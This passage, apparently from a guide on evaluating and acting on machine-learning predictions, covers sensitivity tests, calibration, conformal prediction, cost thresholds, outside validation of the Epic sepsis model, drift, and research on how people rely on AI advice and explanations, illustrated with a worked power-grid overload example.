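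The comparison is more useful if an expert writes down the expected response before seeing the model's, because it is easy to find a reason for almost any result afterwards. Often the expert needs to predict only the direction. Pias, Afrose and colleagues (2025), in *Low responsiveness of machine learning models to critical or deteriorating health conditions*, used this kind of test on models that predict whether a patient will die in hospital from 48 hours of intensive-care data. In one test they changed the scores that doctors use to rate consciousness. One neural network gave a 0.01 risk of death to a patient who could speak and open their eyes but made no movement. When the researchers improved the movement score and left the other two unchanged, the risk rose to 0.58. A doctor can see that the risk moved in the wrong direction without knowing the correct value in either case.

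A single test can mislead, though, because the effect of one input may depend on the others. In the overload example, the effect of high wind ranges from 0.03 in an otherwise quiet hour to 0.42 when demand is high and the parallel line is out, so an operator who tested wind only in a quiet hour would conclude that it hardly mattered.

The average over all four combinations of demand and maintenance is 0.19, which is not the effect in any of them. Averages can even hide an effect completely. Molnar, König and colleagues (2020), in *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models*, give an example with three inputs, each equally likely to be positive or negative:

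Y = 3X₁ − 6X₂ + 12X₂·[X₃ ≥ 0] + random noise

The bracket equals 1 when X₃ is zero or more and 0 otherwise. Raising X₂ by 0.1 raises Y by 0.6 in half the cases and lowers it by 0.6 in the other half. A chart of the average effect is nearly flat, so X₂ appears to have no effect. Molnar and colleagues recommend drawing a separate line for each case, which shows that some rise and others fall.

Pias and colleagues found that the choice of test can also change which model looks best. They started with the records of patients who had healthy vital signs and survived, then made one or more of the signs dangerously abnormal. The table shows how often each model recognised the danger:

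| Model | One vital sign abnormal | Several abnormal |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 37.7% | 6.2% |
| Neural network | 37.8% | 45.7% |
| Larger network that first processes each sign separately | 22.4% | 69.3% |

For each sign, the logistic regression responded to either high values or low values that were out of range, but never both. When the researchers raised all six signs to dangerous levels, the predicted risk fell for every patient.

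These percentages probably understate the models' performance. Doctors reviewed only 18 of the 177,507 altered records, and the researchers labelled the rest using published normal ranges, counting patients with persistently dangerous signs as deaths. But many such patients survive because hospital staff treat them, so a low predicted risk of death may be correct even when the patient is very ill. Death is again the wrong label for a hospital that wants an alarm for serious illness. The labelling problem explains less well the results that run in the wrong direction.

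### Altered records that would never occur

Changing one input and leaving the rest alone can create a record unlike anything in the training data, such as an hour of high wind in which a nearby wind farm produces nothing. This can happen when a person changes the input, just as it can with software that calculates attributions. The model's output for such a record may be little better than a guess.

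Pias and colleagues measured how far their altered records were from the training data. Records with several abnormal signs were at a distance of 33.4, compared with 12.4 for the ordinary test records. They say that this partly explains the poor results but does not excuse them, because real patients could have these conditions. That argument is fair when several signs go wrong together, as in severe illness, but weaker for a patient whose breathing is dangerously slow for two days while everything else stays normal.

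The usual remedy is to change related inputs together, using values from real past cases. Molnar and colleagues warn that a correlation near zero does not prove that two inputs are unrelated, because the usual measure detects only straight-line relationships. An engineer who knows the equipment can help identify which inputs are related. The engineer may still want to test a few unusual records, such as a storm that brings down two lines at once, since rare events can do the most damage. Those results should stay separate from the others because they show how the model behaves where it has little data.

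### Why the model's response is not the effect of acting

Even a realistic test shows only how the model responds. Suppose the network's inputs also include whether managers have put an emergency crew on standby. Managers do this when they expect trouble, so the network has learned to associate standby crews with overloads. Changing "standby" to "no" lowers the predicted probability of an overload, but sending the crew home would not protect the line.

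Molnar and colleagues demonstrated this with an artificial dataset. A model that added up five weighted inputs accounted for 94% of the variation in the result, and all five weights were about a third in size. Yet three of the inputs had no effect on the result, so changing any of them would change the model's prediction but not the result itself.

Someone choosing where to act needs to know how much acting would help:

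benefit of acting = risk if nobody acts − risk if someone acts

Suppose rerouting power would cut one line's overload risk from 0.62 to 0.55 and another's from 0.31 to 0.05. If the operator has time to help only one line, and an overload on either would be equally bad, the second is the better choice because its risk would fall by 0.26 rather than 0.07. A model trained on past records may not even give the risk if nobody acts, because people did act in some of the hours it learned from.

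*Machine Learning Who to Nudge* (Athey, Keleher and Spiess, 2023) analysed an experiment in which the City University of New York sent randomly chosen students reminders to renew their financial aid. In 2017, the reminders raised the share who applied on time from 37% to 43%. The researchers then estimated the benefit of reminding only half of the students. Choosing them at random would give half of the full benefit. Choosing those least likely to apply, who might seem to need a reminder most, would give less than a third. Choosing by the estimated effect of a reminder would give about 68%, and a simpler model that favoured students with middling chances of applying would give about 75%. The reminders probably worked best on students who were already close to applying.

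The result may not carry over to other kinds of help, and one might still choose to help the people at greatest risk because it is fairer. But one cannot tell from a risk score alone whether they will benefit most. At the hospital in Obermeyer's study, too, even a perfect measure of need would have identified the patients who gained most from the programme only if they were also the sickest.

A model can also appear to improve while it does harm. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, describe a hypothetical hospital that gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer. To reduce overtreatment, it starts treating only those who a model predicts will live longest. The model correctly predicts that patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so the hospital stops treating them, even though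 fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy.

Suppose half of the patients have each kind of tumour, and use these invented figures for survival at six months:

| | Slow-growing tumours | Fast-growing tumours | All patients | Model's AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone receives radiotherapy | 70% | 50% | 60% | 0.60 |
| Only patients with slow-growing tumours receive it | 70% | 30% | 50% | 0.70 |

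The model ranks patients better than before because withholding treatment has made its pessimistic predictions come true. But if grid operators respond well to the overload alarm, they will prevent many of the predicted overloads, and the network that predicted them will look less accurate.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove, in a simplified setting, that if a model's probabilities match how often the outcomes occur both before and after doctors start using it, then using the model has not changed those outcomes. They call such a model useless for decisions. This goes slightly too far, because the model might still spare patients the side effects of a treatment that wasn't helping them.

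The most direct way to measure the benefit of acting is a randomised trial like the one in New York. Grid engineers can often use the laws of electricity instead to calculate how power would flow if they restored a line. This calculation is a better guide to that question than the model's response to an altered record.

### Weighing the options against one's own aims

Once the operator knows roughly what each action would do, the remaining question is which result best serves the operator's aims. Kott and colleagues suggest a method from decision analysis in which people score each option on each of their aims, multiply each score by a weight for the importance of the aim, and add up the results:

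total = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + w₃s₃

Suppose the operator can wait, redispatch generators (tell some power stations to produce more and others less) or switch lines so that power takes another route. The scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is better. The weights are in the order of the columns:

| Option | Low cost | Safety | Reversibility | Total with weights 0.3, 0.5, 0.2 | Total with weights 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 |
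|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| Redispatch generators | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| Switch lines | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.72 | 0.70 |

With the first set of weights, switching lines is best. Moving 0.1 of the weight from cost to safety makes redispatching best. If the weight on reversibility stays at 0.2, the two options tie when safety has a weight of 0.525. Two operators who disagree about what to do can therefore see that they agree about the facts but differ over how much weight to give safety relative to cost. They can also see that waiting is best only if safety has a weight below 0.3, so they can drop that option without settling their disagreement.

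The totals depend on scores that may be wrong. If the safety scores come from the overload network, they include its errors. It takes a minute to work out how large an error would change the answer. With the first set of weights, switching lines leads by only 0.02, so lowering its safety score from 0.70 to 0.65 would make redispatching best.

The choice of scale can also change which option wins. Some people stretch each scale so that the worst option gets 0 and the best gets 1. If the operator does this for safety alone, the safety scores become 0, 1 and 0.71. Redispatching now beats switching by 0.75 to 0.73 with the *first* set of weights, although nobody has changed their mind. A weight means little until people know what a move from 0 to 1 represents, such as the difference between a likely power cut and almost no risk of one.

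Adding up scores also lets a low cost make up for poor safety. If the line feeds a hospital with no other supply, the operator may not accept that trade however much money it saves, and should rule out unsafe options before calculating totals. The method compares only the options on the list, so it can't show whether calling back the maintenance crew would be better than all three.

Kott and colleagues also recommend considering several possible futures. If the wind is about to drop, waiting might get a safety score of 0.9, which would raise its total to 0.95 with the first set of weights. Even with perfect safety scores, redispatching would reach only 0.75 and switching 0.87. Waiting is the best option if the wind drops but the worst if it doesn't, so the operator needs to know how likely a drop is.

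## Deciding when a score is good enough to act on

An operator who knows what a precaution costs and what an overload costs can turn a probability into a decision, even if nobody can say how the model produced it. Suppose a precaution costs €25,000 and always prevents an overload that would cost €100,000. Acting costs €25,000 whatever the line would have done. Waiting costs €100,000 if the line overloads and nothing if it doesn't, so at a probability p its expected cost, meaning the average over many such hours, is 100,000p. Acting is cheaper when

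100,000p > 25,000, or p > 0.25

That is why the power company's alarm sounds at 0.25. At 0.62, waiting has an expected cost of €62,000, so the operator should act.

The threshold depends on the costs, so a supplier who doesn't know them can't set it. If the line feeds a hospital and an overload would do €1,000,000 of harm, the threshold falls to 0.025. The alarm would then sound in every hour with at least one of the three conditions.

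Many precautions reduce the risk without eliminating it. A precaution that lowers the risk from p to q is worthwhile when 100,000(p − q) is more than its cost. Rerouting power costs €25,000, so it isn't worthwhile for a line whose risk it cuts by 0.07, which saves €7,000 on average. It becomes just worthwhile if it cuts the risk by 0.26, which saves €26,000 on average.

### Checking and correcting the probabilities

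All this assumes that a score of 0.62 means a 62% chance of overload. Suppose that lines given this score have in fact overloaded 15% of the time. Waiting then costs €15,000 on average, so the operator should wait. The model is poorly calibrated, meaning that its probabilities don't match how often the events happen. It may still rank hours very well, and its AUC would stay the same if someone halved all its probabilities.

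To measure calibration, the company can group hours by score and compare the average score in each group with the share that overloaded. It needs hours that the model did not learn from, preferably from a silent trial, in which the model runs on live data but nobody sees its scores. An invented trial of 1,000 hours might give these results:

| Score | Hours | Average score | Overloads | Share that overloaded |
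|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.10 | 850 | 0.04 | 34 | 0.04 |
| 0.10 to 0.31 | 110 | 0.20 | 11 | 0.10 |
| 0.62 | 40 | 0.62 | 6 | 0.15 |

A common summary, the expected calibration error, averages the gaps and weights each group by its size:

0.85 × 0 + 0.11 × 0.10 + 0.04 × 0.47 ≈ 0.03

The overall result looks excellent because most hours are quiet and the model is right about those. But the gap of 0.47 is in the group where the operator has to decide, so a buyer should ask for the whole table.

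Forty hours are also too few to show whether the true overload rate is below the 25% threshold. With 6 overloads in 40 hours, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 29%. With 60 overloads in 400 hours, the range would be about 12% to 19%, and the company could safely wait.

The simplest correction is to replace each score with the share observed in its group, so that 0.62 becomes 0.15. If the model gives many different scores, an analyst can instead convert them to probabilities by fitting a smooth S-shaped curve (Platt scaling) or a step function that never decreases (isotonic regression). The analyst should fit the correction on one set of cases and check it on another. These corrections don't make the model better at separating dangerous hours from safe ones. A model that gave every hour in the trial a probability of 0.051, the overall rate, would be perfectly calibrated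 but useless for choosing when to act.

Language models need the same test, but it takes more work because someone has to mark each answer right or wrong. The score can be the model's own statement of how sure it is or, if the supplier reveals it, the probability the model gave to the words of its answer. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4's probabilities on multiple-choice questions were well calibrated before the training that made it an assistant, and less so afterwards. That result is no guide to current models, which are several generations newer. A company has to repeat the test on its own questions whenever the supplier changes the model. Running a prompt many times and counting how often the answers agree is no substitute, because a model can make the same mistake almost every time, as Gemma-3-27B did with the random numbers.

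### Conformal prediction

A company may prefer a range that contains the true value nine times out of ten. Conformal prediction produces such ranges from any model, including a black box. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) describes it as requiring minimal assumptions about the data and none about the model.

Suppose another of the company's models forecasts how much power a line will carry. The company wants a 90% range and has data from 99 past hours that were not used to train the model.

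1. For each past hour, calculate the error score, here the difference between the forecast and the actual load, ignoring its sign.
2. Sort the 99 scores from smallest to largest.
3. Multiply 99 + 1 by 0.90, which gives 90, and take the 90th smallest score as the limit. (If the result is not a whole number, round up.) Suppose it is 40 megawatts.
4. Add and subtract the limit from each new forecast. A forecast of 450 megawatts becomes a range of 410 to 490.

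If the line can carry at most 480 megawatts, an overload is plausible. With a forecast of 430, the range would be 390 to 470, so there would be no cause for alarm.

The method works because, if the new hour comes from the same conditions as the other 99, its error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 among the hundred errors. It therefore has a 90% chance of ranking 90 or lower, which puts it within the limit. This reasoning does not depend on how the model works or how good it is. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) explains that a bad model still gets valid ranges, but they are too wide to be useful.

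For a yes/no question, the error score can be 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct answer. If the limit on the error score is 0.70, the program keeps every answer with a probability of at least 0.30. When the probability of overload is 0.15, the program keeps only "no overload". When it is 0.62, the program keeps both answers, because "no overload" has a probability of 0.38.

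The guarantee applies only to the average over all such cases. If 5% of hours end in an overload, a program that always answered "no overload" would be right 95% of the time, exceeding the 90% target while missing every overload. Likewise, if one hour in ten is stormy, ranges that contain the true load in 95% of ordinary hours but only 45% of storm hours still average 90%. Angelopoulos and Bates warn that the basic yes/no method tends to cover difficult groups too rarely and easy ones too often. One remedy is to calculate a separate limit from past storms, or from past overloads. A 90% limit needs at least nine past cases of the relevant kind, and with only nine, the limit is the largest error among them.

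The 90% is also an average over the sets of past cases the company might have collected. With 99 cases, the limit it gets may cover from about 83% to 95% of future hours. If conditions change, the guarantee no longer holds, because the new error is no longer equally likely to have any rank.

### Passing a case to a person

When both answers stay in the set, the program can abstain and pass the case to a person. Whether it should depends on what that person costs and how much they can find out. Suppose an engineer can establish for €5,000 whether an overload is really coming. The company then pays for the precaution only when it is necessary, and its expected cost is

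5,000 + 25,000p

Calling the engineer first costs less than waiting if p is above about 0.07, and less than acting at once if p is below 0.80. At 0.62 the cost is €20,500, so the operator should call the engineer before taking a €25,000 precaution. Real engineers make mistakes and need time, which narrows the range in which asking is worthwhile.

A supplier can make almost any model look accurate by letting it abstain on hard cases. A buyer should therefore ask what share of cases the model leaves to people and how well people handle them.

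A program should also abstain when an input is unlike the training data, and it can't rely on the model's own probability to notice, because networks often give confident scores to unfamiliar inputs. A separate check can look for values outside the recorded range and for combinations that have never occurred, such as the parallel line being out with no crew on site. For a more general check, the analyst picks a measure of strangeness, such as the distance to the nearest training record, and calculates it for n past hours that the model did not learn from. If k of them are at least as strange as the new hour, the program calculates

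(k + 1) / (n + 1)

With 99 past hours for comparison, a new hour stranger than all of them gets a value of 0.01. If the program abstains at 0.05 or below, it will also abstain on about 5% of ordinary hours. This kind of check can't detect a change that the inputs don't record, such as a worn cable.

### What outside testing found in the Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which supplies patient-record software to much of the US health system, released a model that gives each hospital patient a sepsis score from 0 to 100 several times an hour. According to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Epic built the model from 405,000 patient encounters and reported AUCs of 0.76 to 0.83. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

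An external validation is a test on cases from somewhere other than where the developer got its data, usually by independent researchers. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, carried one out on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital and found an AUC of 0.63. With alerts at scores of 6 or more, their figures work out as follows:

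| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model caught 33% of sepsis cases (its sensitivity). It alerted staff to 18% of all patients, and 12% of those had sepsis. Only 183 of the sepsis patients it caught had not already received timely antibiotics, so there were 38 alerts for each patient who might have received them sooner because of an alert.

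Tech Brew (2021) reported that the model was "only correct 63% of the time", which misreads the AUC. A program that never raised an alert would have been correct for 93% of these stays. Weighing the burden of acting against the patient's risk gives a better idea of the model's value. Patients with an alert had a 12% risk, and those without one had a 5.4% risk. If a check is worthwhile at any risk above 4%, staff should check everybody, and if it is worthwhile only above 15%, an alert alone doesn't justify it. An alert changes the decision only for actions that become worthwhile at a risk between 5.4% and 12%.

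Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, blamed the gap between the two sets of AUCs on how Epic defined sepsis. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports that Epic identified cases from billing codes and dated each one from when a clinician intervened. The model therefore learned to predict when clinicians would recognise sepsis, which they sometimes miss.

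Epic replied that a higher threshold, with fewer false alarms, would suit doctors and nurses. A hospital should choose its own threshold, and Michigan's was within the range of 5 to 8 that Epic recommended. But a higher threshold would have missed even more cases than the two-thirds that Michigan's missed, and changing the threshold does not change the AUC.

Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, then asked how much the model added to what doctors already suspected. They used 77,582 stays at the same hospital, 4.9% of which involved sepsis, and varied which scores they counted:

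| Scores counted | AUC | Sepsis cases caught | Alerts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Also before any test or treatment for suspected sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

By the last measure, an alert was useless, since about 5% of all patients had sepsis anyway. Part of the drop is because records contain less information early in a stay. The performance of a simple model that ignored doctors' orders also fell, but by less, from 0.60 to 0.51.

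Results at other hospitals varied. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a 2023 comparison of nine hospitals, which found that the model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined three studies, covering more than 900,000 cases, and got an AUC of 0.65.

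### Whether an explanation would have revealed the fault

Epic's first version was a form of logistic regression, so an expert could have read it if Epic had published the weights. The expert would have seen antibiotics among the inputs, which should have been worrying because doctors order antibiotics when they already suspect an infection. An attribution beside each alert could have given the same clue. If doctors had seen that the score jumped because of their own prescription, they would have known that the alert added nothing new.

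The clue would not have shown how badly the model performed. Nobody could have worked out from the weights that it would miss two-thirds of cases, because that depends on the patients, and explanations of alerts don't cover patients who never trigger one. The weights also don't show that the labels were billing codes. The clue might even have led to the wrong repair. Kamran and colleagues found an AUC of 0.55 for scores from before the first order for antibiotics or fluids, but 0.49 for scores from before the first order for a blood culture or lactate test. The second task is harder because doctors tend to order the tests earlier, but removing antibiotics from the model would quite possibly have left most of the problem. An explanation could have persuaded hospitals to test the model sooner, but they would still have needed to test it.

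### The second version

Epic released a new model in 2022. It combines many decision trees, which makes it harder to read than the first, but each health system can train it on its own records. It also uses a newer international definition of sepsis, as Epic told Becker's Hospital Review, in *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 encounters at four health systems. For each one, they found the score at which alerts would catch 60% of sepsis cases:

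| Health system | AUC | Score needed | Alerts that were right | Sepsis cases excluded for lack of an early blood count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 30.1% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 15.4% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 9.8% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 20.0% |

The new version beat the old one everywhere, and its AUC was still 0.80 to 0.90 for scores from before doctors showed any sign of suspecting sepsis. But a threshold copied from Emory would not be suitable in Michigan. The last column shows a drawback of abstaining. Epic advises hospitals to disregard scores from the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet, and the researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis in that gap, so the AUCs don't measure how well the model works for those patients.

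Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran a silent trial of the new version on 198,494 encounters in Massachusetts. The AUC was 0.89 under the definition used in training, but a score of 60 doesn't mean a 60% risk of sepsis. Even at the highest thresholds, no more than half of the flagged patients had sepsis. The calibration error was 0.05, which is larger than the proportion of patients who had sepsis (2.9%). Giving everyone a score of 2.9% would have reduced the error to zero.

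At a threshold of 9, the model caught 82% of cases, with nearly eight false alarms for each correct one. That is acceptable if the response is a quick look at the patient, but much less acceptable if it is a course of antibiotics. Dutta and colleagues similarly found a net benefit only where false alarms do little harm. Neither study measured whether the new model saves lives.

By August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations were using the new version, according to Epic, and more than 100 still used the old one.

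### Drift

A model that passes an outside test can later drift, or get worse, when the cases change or when people change how they record or respond to them. The evidence on the first Epic model is mixed. Mayo Clinic Platform's *Early Recognition of Sepsis Looks Much More Doable Now* (2022) describes an analysis by the news site STAT, which found that the model's predictive value dropped significantly as the mix of patients changed during the COVID-19 pandemic. Kamran and colleagues cite work that found similar AUCs for patients with and without COVID-19, despite a large difference in the number of alerts. Both findings could be true, for different hospitals and periods. The second shows that monitoring the AUC isn't enough, because a model can keep ranking patients equally well while its alerts overwhelm the staff.

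Dutta and colleagues found no drift in the new version, but their trial lasted less than six months and no clinician saw the scores. Once people respond to a model, they change the data used to evaluate it. For example, Wong, Currey and colleagues point out that alerts may lead doctors to order more cultures and antibiotics, which are part of the definition of sepsis, so the model could appear more accurate than it is. They found no significant change in recorded sepsis rates at their four sites, which makes a large effect of this kind less likely.

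The power company can watch for drift by comparing the number of overloads it expects with the number that occur. If 200 hours have a score of 0.31, it should expect about 62 overloads, and chance alone would rarely move the count by more than 13. If only 30 occur, the score now corresponds to a risk of 15%, below the threshold for taking a €25,000 precaution that always works. The cause might be a new cable that carries more power, in which case the company should recalibrate or retrain the model. Or operators might be heeding the alarm and preventing overloads. To tell which, the company has to record every precaution and have engineers calculate whether the line would have overloaded without it.

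## Giving the advice to people and deciding when to overrule it

The person who receives a model's advice can reject it, however well the company has tested the model. Suppose the overload model predicts that a line will fail in the next hour, and the operator thinks it will hold. Kott and colleagues argue that if a machine is right more often than people with the same time and resources, a person who disagrees with it should on average follow it. They see the difficulty as convincing people to do so against their own judgment.

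### When it pays to overrule

Suppose the model and the operator each predicted whether an overload would occur in each of 1,000 difficult hours. The model was right in 900 hours, the operator in 800, and both in 750. Only the model was right in 150 hours, and only the operator in 50. An operator who always followed the model would therefore have been right 100 more times than one who never did, so Kott and colleagues are correct about the average disagreement.

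Some disagreements favour the operator much more than others, though. Suppose 40 of them turned on something the model could not see, such as a phone call from the maintenance crew to say that the parallel line would be back in ten minutes:

| | Hours | Model right | Operator right |
|---|---|---|---|
| They agree | 800 | 750 | 750 |
| They disagree about something the model cannot see | 40 | 10 | 30 |
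| They disagree for other reasons | 160 | 140 | 20 |
| Total | 1,000 | 900 | 800 |

An operator who overruled the model only in those 40 hours would have been right 750 + 30 + 140 = 920 times, which is better than either could do alone. But if the operator had also overruled the model in 40 of the other disagreements, where people are right only one time in eight, the total would have fallen to 890, which is worse than never overruling the model. The highest possible total was 950, because in 50 hours the operator and the model agreed on the wrong answer.

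These totals count both kinds of mistake equally, but a missed overload is worse than an unneeded precaution if an overload costs €100,000 and a precaution that always works costs €25,000. With those costs, the operator should overrule a prediction that the line is safe if people are right in more than a quarter of such disagreements, but should overrule a prediction of an overload only if people are right in more than three-quarters of them.

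An explanation can help by showing what information the model used. If it lists maintenance as the main reason for the alarm, an operator who has just spoken to the crew will realise that the model didn't have the information from that call. Researchers have tested whether people use explanations to catch mistakes, mostly with disappointing results.

### Accepting too much and rejecting too much

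Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice without checking it, can be very strong. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI recognised that ingredient in 75% of the meals. On the meals the AI got wrong, people working without it picked the right ingredient 49% of the time. People who saw its suggestion with an explanation did so 8% of the time and copied its mistake 64% of the time.

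People also make the opposite error, called algorithm aversion, when they reject advice from a machine that they would accept from a person. In a recent experiment with a language model, people both accepted too much bad advice and rejected too much good advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people whether used cars were reasonably priced. GPT-5.1 gave advice on each car, and the researchers chose the cars so that its advice was right 75% of the time. Participants overruled the advice in 30.5% of their decisions. Per 1,000 decisions, they overruled it 305 times, wrongly in 208 cases and rightly in 97. Accepting all the advice would have given 750 right answers, but participants gave only about 639.

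The participants rejected wrong advice more often (39% of the time) than right advice (28%). But right advice was three times as common, so they needed to be far more selective for overruling to help on balance. They received a fixed payment and had little reason to examine each car closely. The experiment also had no group without advice, so it can't show whether the advice improved or worsened people's decisions.

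### Whether explanations help people find the mistakes

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, recruited 1,626 people for three tasks: judging whether beer reviews were positive, judging whether book reviews were positive, and answering questions from the US law school entrance test. They chose examples on which the AI was about as accurate as people, so that each could correct the other. On beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence reached 89%, and those who also saw the words behind the answer highlighted reached 88%. Explanations made no significant difference in any of the three tasks.

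On beer reviews and law school questions, an explanation of the AI's answer tended to make people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. But on book reviews, explanations helped when the AI was wrong, perhaps because most people could easily see its mistakes and learned to rely on it less.

Mishra and colleagues found a similar pattern with explanations written by GPT-5.1. Explanations raised acceptance of right advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. Participants rejected 40.0% of the wrong advice without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could be due to chance. Overall accuracy rose by about 3 percentage points, although people were no better at telling right advice from wrong.

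When the machine is usually right, an explanation can raise accuracy without helping people tell right advice from wrong. If it raises acceptance of both by 4 points, accuracy rises by 2 points when the advice is right 75% of the time, but falls by 0.8 points when it is right only 40% of the time. A buyer should therefore ask for separate results on the cases where the advice was wrong.

*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a benefit, but participants saw only correct advice, so the study can't show whether they would have overruled wrong advice. Even when an AI assistant helps, its explanations may add little. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction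 and 88.5% when they also had a saliency map. The additional gain with the saliency map could be due to chance.

A 2023 *JAMA* study by Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested whether explanations protect people from a bad model. According to The Hospitalist, 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states used records and chest X-rays to diagnose patients who had acute respiratory failure. Each clinician saw two cases without AI predictions and six with them. Some predictions came from a reasonable model and others from one the researchers had deliberately biased. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* gives the example of a model that predicted pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over. About half of the clinicians also saw heat maps showing which parts of the X-ray the model had used.

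| Change from the 73% accuracy without AI | Without heat maps | With heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The researchers had expected the heat maps to expose the biased models, because the maps highlighted areas unrelated to the illness, such as low-density bones. But to catch the error, a clinician had to notice the bone, realise that the model was using it as a sign of age, and discard the prediction. A plain statement that the model had relied on the patient's age might have worked better. The study was an online survey, so it can't show how clinicians would behave with a patient in front of them.

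Being able to read a model doesn't automatically help people decide when to follow its advice. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) recruited 3,800 people for four experiments on apartment prices. Within each experiment, everyone saw essentially the same predictions, but only some people saw the formula behind them. The simplest formula used only floor area and the number of bathrooms. People who saw it were best at guessing what the model would predict, but on ordinary apartments they followed the model no more closely than other participants did, even though following it would have made them more accurate.

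The researchers also included a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. The model greatly overpriced it because its formula added $350,000 for each bathroom. In the first two experiments, people who could see the formula corrected this mistake less than people who couldn't. The difference disappeared in the third experiment, in which people estimated all the prices before they saw the model. It returned in the fourth, except when a message warned people that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. The researchers think the extra numbers distracted people from the apartment.

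The participants were laypeople working with one kind of formula, so experts might do better. The result is also compatible with the pneumonia case, where researchers found the asthma error by studying a model before anyone used it. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues similarly read their own formula, saw how much it added for bathrooms, and designed the odd apartment to exploit this. A readable model may therefore help an engineer with time to look for faults more than an operator making a decision.

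Explanations probably work best when they make the advice easy to check. Mishra and colleagues cite research in which people's ability to verify a claim themselves predicted their reliance better than whether they received an explanation. For example, someone can check "The model assumes that the parallel line will be out all hour" with a phone call. A bar chart that gives maintenance a share of 0.25 is harder to turn into a question, even if it represents the model accurately.

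### Whether people and machines do better together

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They expressed each difference in standard deviations, so that they could compare tasks with different scales. A positive figure means that people and AI together did better than the comparison:

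| Results included | Compared with | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| All | People alone | +0.64 |
| All | Whichever was better alone | −0.23 |
| Choosing between fixed options | Whichever was better alone | −0.27 |
| Creating something, such as text or an image | Whichever was better alone | +0.19 (could be chance) |
| People were better than the AI | Whichever was better alone | +0.46 |
| The AI was better than people | Whichever was better alone | −0.54 |

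AI usually helped people, but when the AI was better than they were at a task, the two together usually did worse than the AI alone. In one study, the AI was right 73% of the time on each of two tasks. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, so the AI was more accurate without them. When identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI.

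The model in the overload example is better than the operator, and the experiments found losses in such cases. The company therefore shouldn't assume that its operators will reach 920, although that total is possible. Models have improved a great deal since June 2023, so they probably now outperform people in more tasks. If the law or the company's rules require a person to decide, the comparison with people alone matters more, and its results are much more encouraging.

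Neither explanations nor confidence figures made a significant difference across the experiments. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the experiments varied in many other ways, and some explanations may have helped while others did harm. Vaccaro and colleagues would prefer that researchers study how to divide the work between people and models. For example, a company could let the model forecast the load and have an engineer handle whatever depends on the crew's plans. Only three of the experiments had assigned parts of a task in advance like this, and their average result was positive but could have been due to chance.

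### Confidence figures

The simplest addition to a piece of advice is a figure for how likely it is to be right. It takes a second to read, and with it the people judging beer reviews did better than either the AI or people alone, though Bansal and colleagues first had to recalibrate the AI because its original confidence figures were poor. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) cites several studies in which showing a model's uncertainty helped people recognise unreliable advice. Language models can also express doubt in words. *Is That Clear?* (2026) cites evidence that people rely less on an answer when the model expresses uncertainty in the first person, which is an improvement only if the model expresses doubt mainly when its answers are wrong.

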